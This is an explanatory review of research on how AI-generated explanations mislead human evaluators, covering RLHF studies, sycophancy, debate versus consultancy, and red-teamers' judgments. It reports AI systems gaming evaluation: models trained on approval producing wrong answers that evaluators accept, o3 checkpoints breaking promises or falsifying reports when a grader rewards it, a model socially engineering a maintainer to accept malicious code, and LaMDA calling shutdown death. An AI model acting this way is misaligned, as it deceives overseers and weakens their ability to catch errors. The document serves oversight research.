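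Comparing these results with those of Irons and colleagues suggests that a model's explanation does the most harm when people have nothing to check it against. No experiment here tested this directly by giving some people the evidence and withholding it from others. Evidence also does not always prevent the harm, since the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment could see the whole quote and still adopted most of GPT-4's labels. Their task required interpretation, so the quote could not settle which label was right the way an article can settle where a study took place.

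### A measure of whether errors can be caught

If explanations can make people more likely to accept errors, developers need a way to test the explanations as well as the answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes "error verifiability", which is how well a model's justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is correct.

To measure it, they first record whether a judge reaches the right verdict from the answer alone. This sorts the cases into four groups: right answers the judge accepted or rejected, and wrong answers the judge accepted or rejected. They then calculate how often verdicts are correct in each group when the justification is available, and average the four rates with equal weight.

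A score of 1 means that every verdict was correct, and guessing would score 0.5. A model can't raise its score just by sounding convincing, because a judge who accepts every answer after reading the justifications is correct on all the right answers and mistaken on all the wrong ones, which averages 0.5. A judge who ignores the justifications and repeats the first verdict also averages 0.5.

Across seven models and five sets of test questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because judges found their wrong answers harder to spot. Rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably help. Two methods that, unlike rewording, gave the judge new information helped. The one for maths compared each answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. The one for factual questions had a stronger model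 check each claim and mark the doubtful ones.

Most of these judges were language models, so the results may not carry over to human raters. In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement between the human and AI judges was about halfway between chance and perfect, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as high.

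### Does expertise protect?

Most of the people in these experiments were online workers or students. Schroeder and colleagues left open whether experts would be harder to sway. The best evidence on this question comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice about cases with known answers.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones. It fell least among the very experienced, from 82% to 46%.

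In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI system had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. With false marks, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With only nine readers, this difference could reflect the skill of a few individuals.

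Experience probably protects people by letting them reach the answer on their own. Palod and colleagues saw the same pattern on a small scale. When people saw only the model's answer, those who said they knew how to solve the problem judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they didn't. But people who said they knew how and saw arguments on both sides were right only 62% of the time. This group was too small for a firm conclusion, but an argument against a right answer might create needless doubt in people who can solve the problem themselves.

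An expert can also judge a case correctly and still make the wrong decision about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19% of the cases they classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. A red-teamer might similarly describe a failure accurately but recommend too mild a response because the model's account made the failure sound minor.

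### Training and citations

Training people to evaluate AI output critically doesn't seem to be enough to stop its errors from influencing them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

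After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points across all six cases. If the harm was confined to the three cases with errors, scores on those were about 28 points lower. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether bad advice left the doctors worse off than no advice.

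Explanations and citations don't solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors who treat skin conditions to answer multiple-choice questions. The doctors then saw a model's answer with the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. After they were allowed to change their own answers, their overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

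*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats decisions like these as signal detection, in which accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false positive. Doctors who thought at least one passage supported the model's answer switched to right advice 77% of the time, but they also abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which the model was wrong. Doctors who saw no support switched to right advice 34% of the time and abandoned a right answer in 2 of 25 cases. In signal detection terms, doctors who saw support had a much lower criterion, meaning they accepted advice more readily. There were too few cases to say whether discriminability, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, differed.

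Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages generously. Trusting an answer that appeared to have support was also generally sensible, since the model was right 93% of the time when most doctors thought a citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. That trust was misplaced in the minority of cases where the model was wrong but its sources appeared to support it.

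These doctors were trying to diagnose patients with the help of a tool, whereas developers hire expert raters to find a tool's mistakes. Being told to look for mistakes may make people more critical, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Do experts know when they have been influenced?

The clearest evidence that experts can miss an influence on their judgment comes from property valuation rather than AI. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgment. Experience had apparently helped the agents explain their valuations better without making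 them any less influenced by the asking price.

Requarth also cites a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Requarth points out that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

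Some doctors recognise that they are deferring to AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. They gave a mixture of reasons for changing a rating, including that the system had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the system more than their own first judgment.

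Unlike many raters, these trainees had recorded their own reading before they saw the AI system's, so they could see that their reading had changed and only had to explain why. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* also gave their labels before seeing the model's.

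## Does training on human approval make models more convincing when they are wrong?

Training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, even if nobody intends it to. The main experiment that tested this on human judges used small models, and flaws in its reading task probably exaggerated the effect. How often this happens in ordinary training is still uncertain.

### How approval can rise without correctness

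Developers who want correct answers can rarely measure correctness directly at the scale training requires, so they train the model to increase the learned reward, which only predicts human approval.

If raters approve of some answers because they sound authoritative, the reward model will score answers that sound authoritative highly, and the language model will produce more of them. People who judge the new answers are influenced by the same quality, so approval rises whether or not more of the answers are right. This can happen without the model having a goal of deceiving anyone, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

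In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a standard formula for an idealised version of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

Here *β* is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

Suppose raters who compare two equally correct answers choose the more assertive one 60% of the time. The odds are 3 to 2, so under the Bradley–Terry model assertiveness adds about 0.4 points of reward, and each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by 1.5. If 20% of the model's answers were assertive before training, a *β* of 5 would raise that to about 65%. If people approve of 70% of assertive answers and 50% of plain ones, approval would rise from 54% to 63% even though the number of correct answers stayed the same.

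Raters favour correct answers to some extent, so training on their approval can also make models correct more often. But when a model can't solve a problem, a better-sounding argument may be its only way to get a higher score.

The learned reward can rise even when it contains no information about quality. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had reward models pick the best. One of these models was trained on data in which a random half of the raters' choices were reversed, which makes the data pure noise. A reward model trained on the original data scored this model's picks no higher than random ones. Yet the more replies the noise-trained model had to choose from, the higher it scored its own picks.

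### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested with real people whether training on human approval makes models more convincing when they are wrong. They trained two models with about seven billion parameters each, small even in 2024, and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests each.

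The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

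The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programming evaluators were 10 students with Python experience. They had ten minutes, could write and run their own tests, and earned from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. The researchers had dismissed people who did badly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to mislead than average.

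Each evaluator saw a question only once and didn't know which version of the model had answered it. The table shows the results for 250 questions per task.

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
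| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they show that people became more likely to accept wrong answers to the same questions. In the first reading set-up, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones (in signal detection terms, their discriminability fell), rather than simply readier to approve everything. Mistaken verdicts are either approvals of wrong outputs or rejections of right ones, so subtracting them from all approvals leaves the right outputs people approved minus the right outputs they rejected. This difference rose by only 2 points in the second reading set-up and hardly changed in programming. Since the share of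 right outputs also barely changed, people approved right outputs about as often as before, and almost all of the extra approval went to wrong ones. In the first reading set-up, the difference fell by nearly 10 points, which means that people also rejected more right outputs.

### What a developer would see

A rise in approval can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them correctly, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers, or 40. If they also approve 41% of the wrong answers (the false positive rate), that adds 20.5 wrong answers on average, so 66% of the approved answers are correct. If the false positive rate rises to 65%, they approve 32.5 wrong answers, and only 55% of the approved answers are correct.

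Overall approval rose from 60.5% to 72.5%. A developer who tracked only approval would see an improvement, although the model was no more accurate and its approved answers were less likely to be right.

The evaluators' confidence wouldn't have revealed the problem either. After RLHF, evaluators on the reading task were more often 100% confident when they labelled a wrong answer correct. On the programming task, the increase was mainly in verdicts at 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew how easy it is to miss a bug. The payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure, so these figures aren't an exact measure of how sure they felt.

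People used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it (558 seconds, compared with 540), so less effort doesn't explain the mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF, which means the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

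Wen and colleagues found that evaluators became worse judges, but didn't ask them whether the model's arguments had changed their verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the evaluators would have denied being influenced.

### How wrong outputs became more convincing

Evaluators' reasons for their verdicts helped the researchers see what had changed. The reading model already invented evidence before RLHF, but evaluators often noticed that the evidence was irrelevant, or that an argument for one answer ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments consistently supported one answer, and their reasoning errors were subtler.

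The trained model also chose more persuasive quotations. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both the original model and the trained model wrongly answered that they were aliens. An evaluator rejected the original model's argument because its quotation didn't show that the Belphins weren't robots. The trained model quoted other parts of the story, and its evaluator wrote that the argument "provides the evidence needed".

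In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. In one case, evaluators caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but were misled by the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

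The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. They contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The model gave no argument for its programs, so training on approval can also exploit how people check an output.

To test whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers trained the models again with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This is good evidence that the problem came from using a reward that imitated human approval rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

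The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was writing it, but it did little better than chance here. This fits the idea that a model can mislead people without any hidden intention, although the detector may have missed the relevant signal.

### Was this ordinary training?

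The most serious criticism came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original code and found that it cut each reading passage to a few hundred tokens during training and gave the reward models no passage at all. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

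In most cases, the model therefore could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. About the best the model could do was argue well for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, but gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. They also used a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at around 50%.

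The first author of the original paper replied that earlier experiments on AI oversight had also withheld the full story from human judges, and the team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This defence has some merit, because reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes and the evaluators had three. But the evaluators could look for a quotation in the passage, while the reward model didn't have the passage at all, which the original paper didn't mention. The reading results are best understood as showing what happens when a reward can't detect mistakes, a situation a competent developer would try to avoid.

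The new experiment doesn't settle the question, however, because no people judged its outputs. A model can become both more accurate overall and more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose accuracy rose from 50% to 72% while the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approve, rose from 41% to 65%. Out of 100 answers, the number of wrong ones would fall from 50 to 28, but people would still approve about 18 of them, compared with 20 or 21 before.

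In another test, Chandna and colleagues kept their other changes but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they report that "reward hacking", which they define as reward rising while correctness *falls*, disappeared. This weakens the original claim less than it may seem, because that claim was only that approval can rise while correctness fails to improve.

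The programming result is better supported. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the rest were complete. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this part of the experiment with these flaws fixed. The programming experiment's main weaknesses are that it had only ten evaluators and that its reward was a very weak check.

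On both tasks, the evaluators might have caught more errors with more time or expertise, neither of which Wen and colleagues varied. They asked for a simple verdict on one output, whereas raters more often compare two. Today's models could solve most of these problems, and a model that can find the right answer has less need to make a wrong one convincing. The concern about newer models is tasks so hard that neither the model nor the rater can reliably tell what is right. Neither team tested human judges with a newer model on such tasks.

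### People reward agreement

Approval and correctness can also diverge when a model agrees with someone who is mistaken. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises an early analysis of this problem, apparently the 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues that first documented sycophancy across several commercial assistants. In existing human preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views.

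More recently, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed how agreement affects people's ratings, using experiments in which 2,405 Americans considered conflicts between people. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

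Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. But the replies also made them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many apparently mistook agreement for an independent opinion.

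The replies that participants preferred therefore made them worse judges of their own behaviour, at least by the forum's standards. However, the experiments compared endorsement with criticism, with no neutral condition, so part of the difference could come from people disliking criticism.

The participants were also judging advice about themselves, or about someone they imagined being. A paid rater reading a reply to a stranger's question has less reason to feel flattered, so the results apply more directly to feedback from a chatbot's own users, including people who write their own prompts on Chatbot Arena. Chandna and colleagues are sceptical about the reading experiment but accept that training on users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

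Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on this preference makes a model more sycophantic. Under light training, sycophancy rises if replies that endorse a user's false belief score higher on average than replies that correct it. Under heavier training, a few endorsements with extremely high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if corrections score higher on average. The effect is small for questions on which the original model almost never endorses the false belief, because training has few sycophantic replies to reinforce.

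Their computational experiments found that some reward models scored agreement above correction on a meaningful share of prompts. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy in today's chatbots comes from raters. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of the cases that forum users had condemned, but did not test why.

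### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Training could reinforce tricks that happen to work even if the model has no representation of the person or system judging it. A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards, and then do that even when its developers or users want something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

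The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and company leaders who insisted on honesty. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish it.

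In a late version of o3, the copy trained to expect a grader that rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time. The copy trained to expect a grader that rewarded honesty broke its promise 9% of the time, even though its documents said that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. In an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model could falsify reports.

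The late version had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that they made it less honest. The other copy, however, became far more honest once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour seems to have depended largely on what it expected to earn reward.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader over users or company leaders grew during training. The increase was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

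An automated system graded the code in these experiments, so the results don't show that models tailor arguments to human raters. They do suggest how the problem could get worse. A model that has only learned tricks that worked in training may fail to mislead a rater who checks answers in a new way, but one that can work out what a particular rater looks for could adapt its explanation to that rater. It might also behave well in a test because it predicts that the test will reward good behaviour, which would make its score a poor guide to its behaviour when nobody is grading it.

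## What happens to overseers and red-teamers who depend on the model's own account?

People who rely on a model to explain its own answers tend to trust those answers too much, and doing their own research doesn't reliably correct this. Showing them arguments for both sides can help, mainly when the model is wrong. There seem to be no published experiments on whether a model's arguments sway red-teamers, so conclusions about that group are mostly inference.

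### The overseer's difficulty

Suppose an overseer who isn't a surgeon has to decide whether a model's answer about surgery is right. The most helpful source may be the model itself, which can define the terms, explain its reasoning and respond to objections. But if the model's answer is wrong, its explanations may be wrong too.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a potential trap in which people want help from AI systems where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgment to know whether the systems are reliable there. To get around this, scalable oversight research looks for methods that let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

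Overseers may not start out neutral. They often know or can guess the model's answer before they begin checking. Someone deciding whether a model is truthful when it describes itself as safe may lean towards believing it, because it is right about so many other things.

A model may also try to win the overseer's approval. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions an incident in which a model trying to solve a cyber security challenge used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, so this was an attempt to persuade an overseer.

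### Questioning the model

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people in the UK. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first guess as a probability, questioned an OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then gave a second probability. They could not use any other source. The paper names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the model.

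The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. They had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly.

The conversations raised the average probability that people gave to the model's answer from 53% to 81%. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less far. The average shift would take someone who began at 50% to about 82% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong.

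Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it from different angles. The rest were mostly slips or conversations that produced nothing useful. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it won't expose a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

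Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did. They were also right more often when that answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but reading the arguments did not detectably increase how much people improved. The probabilities they gave were slightly less accurate, probably because trusting the model was right on three questions out of four.

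### Researching the answer independently

The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

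Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, when the question was which of two options best translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, GPT-4 suggested looking up the verb in each option.

Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Each of them spent around 16 hours on research and did no better than someone who accepted every answer. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

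Looking things up made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a later group who were paid an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who checks a few statements in a wrong answer and finds them true may end up trusting its conclusion.

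Alternatively, the questions themselves may have been misleading. If ordinary web searches lead non-experts towards the same mistake GPT-4 made, research would increase their confidence in that mistake even if they had no bias towards the model.

In a comparison group, ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen the answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. We would expect this if seeing the model's answers pulled both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own score of 75%, but a group of ten provides only weak evidence.

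Neither experiment reports whether people recognised how much the model had influenced them.

### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The result suggested that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it well.

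Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging pattern. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

With that strategy, a person can beat the model without being able to spot its mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 65 of 100 questions, and a person knows the answers to 20. If the model would have missed 7 of those 20, the person can raise the score to 72 by answering the 20 and deferring to the model on the other 80. But if the model improves to 95, it would miss only about one of the 20, and the person would add only about one point.

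Longer conversations could also just be a sign of harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model made people less accurate. It also didn't appear in the reading comprehension half of the experiment, where people may have had skills that the model lacked.

### One adviser or two?

In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a person judges whether it is correct. Researchers usually assign the answer at random, so the model argues for the correct one half the time. Recchia and colleagues instead let the model argue for the answer it preferred, which is closer to what an overseer would face.

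In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes early results on debate as mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. A year later, debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

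Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2024, with language models as debaters. Human judges benefited substantially from debate, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. In consultancy, however, judges agreed more with stronger consultants, which made the verdicts less accurate.

Two more recent experiments compared consultancy and debate with human judges.

| Experiment | Set-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
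|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. They could question GPT-4o over three rounds, with the model playing the consultants and debaters.

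In the consultancy results, the share of judges who agreed with the consultant rose about as much when it argued for the wrong answer (from 39% to 63%) as when it argued for the right one (from 62% to 84%). In signal detection terms, judges' discriminability barely changed (*d′* went from about 0.6 to 0.7), but their criterion fell from about 0 to −0.7, meaning they became much readier to accept whatever the consultant argued for.

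In a study by Rahman and colleagues, judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time after a consultant argued against it. That is limited resistance, though the researchers suggest that people often resist a consultant who disagrees with them.

Debate helped largely by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancy sessions. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

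Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and chose little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant 16 points, while consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate.

The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks because the judges began at 41%, and a debate that merely confused them into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%. Comparing the final accuracies, 58% after debate and 49% after consultancy, is safer. With about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, chance could easily produce that difference.

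### When do opposing arguments cancel out?

A simple model shows why debate might work. Suppose a fluent argument multiplies the odds that a judge accepts its conclusion by *k*, and that being right multiplies them by a further *t*. A lone consultant then multiplies the odds by *k* when it is wrong and by *k* × *t* when it is right. In a debate, the wrong side's argument pulls against the right side's, so the odds of the right answer change by

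(*k* × *t*) / *k* = *t*.

The fluency cancels out and only the advantage of being right remains.

Rahman and colleagues' results fit this surprisingly well. Their consultants multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.6 when they were wrong and 3.2 when they were right, so *t* was about 1.24. The debate judges started at 63%, or odds of 1.72 to 1. Multiplying by 1.24 gives 2.13 to 1, or 68% accuracy. The actual figure was 70%. The match may be partly luck, since the model assumes all judges and claims are alike.

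The two values of *k* cancel only if the debaters are equally persuasive. With *t* at only 1.24, a debater on the wrong side whose arguments were 25% more effective on this scale would, on average, move judges away from the truth.

Using the same model for both debaters makes them roughly equal in skill, but one side may still be easier to argue. A false answer may be simple and match what the judge already believes, while the true one needs a long explanation. Earlier work had also found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously.

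Being right may also give a debater no advantage if the judge can't check anything that either side says. The best early results came from debates where the debaters had a text the judge lacked. On questions of value, such as how offensive a joke is, there may be no right answer for *t* to favour, and debate can then make a verdict less one-sided but not more accurate.

Whether debate beats consultancy also depends on how often the model is right. If Rahman and colleagues' consultants had been right 75% of the time and judges had reacted to them in the same way, the judges would have been right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than with debate. But they would have caught only 37% of the model's errors, whereas debate judges might have caught around 70%. Debate is therefore more attractive to an overseer who needs to catch rare mistakes than to someone who just wants a good answer.

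The 70% figure is for a judge who doesn't know which side the model favours. Overseers usually know, as did the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment who asked the model for its answer. Reading both arguments helped those participants when the model was wrong, but many still deferred to it.

### Where a red-teamer's judgment comes in

A model's text could influence at least three judgments that red-teamers make: whether an output is harmful, how severe the harm is, and whether to believe the model's explanation of what it did.

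Red-teamers can disagree about what counts as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran automated evaluators from them on identical outputs. The evaluators sometimes disagreed, which could change the conclusions of comparisons between models. Some counted any response that wasn't a refusal as harmful, while others counted only responses that could plausibly cause harm. A red-teamer without a clear standard could be drawn to whichever standard the model's answer implies.

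Human judgments of harm can also depend on wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found prompts with the same dangerous content whose harm ratings differed by 100 points because of phrasing. These were extreme cases, and the raters judged prompts rather than a model's arguments, but the results suggest that a calm, technical tone could make a dangerous output seem milder than it is.

A model's remarks could also lower a severity rating. Suppose a model gives a red-teamer instructions for making a toxic chemical, then adds that the information is in any textbook. A red-teamer who isn't a chemist might lower the rating from "high" to "medium" as a result. The remark may be true, but the red-teamer would be relying on the tested model's own account of how dangerous its answer is.

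A model explaining its own behavior most closely resembles consultancy. If a model deletes a file and says it misread the instructions, a red-teamer may have no other account of what happened. The experiments with consultants suggest that the red-teamer would accept a fluent explanation almost as easily if it were false.

However, red-teamers might be better protected than the people in those experiments, because they expect the system to misbehave and can repeat a conversation to see whether the explanation changes. The closest research on red-teamers seems to concern other influences, such as the instructions they receive (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026).

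### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, is the best-known example of a tester who came to believe a model's account of itself. He began testing the chatbot LaMDA in autumn 2021 to find out whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language (Tiku, 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*).

When Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA turned to religion, he noticed it talking about its rights and personhood, and pursued the subject. They discussed Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires robots to protect themselves unless this would harm a human or disobey an order. Lemoine thought the law made robots slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler is a slave, and Lemoine answered that butlers get paid. LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine saw this as a sign of self-awareness,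 and later called it "the thing that led me down the rabbit hole."

In April 2022, Lemoine sent Google executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" In it, LaMDA described being turned off as "exactly like death for me." Google reviewed and rejected the claims. It put Lemoine on leave in June and, according to Bove (2023), dismissed him that summer for breaking its confidentiality policy by publishing the conversations.

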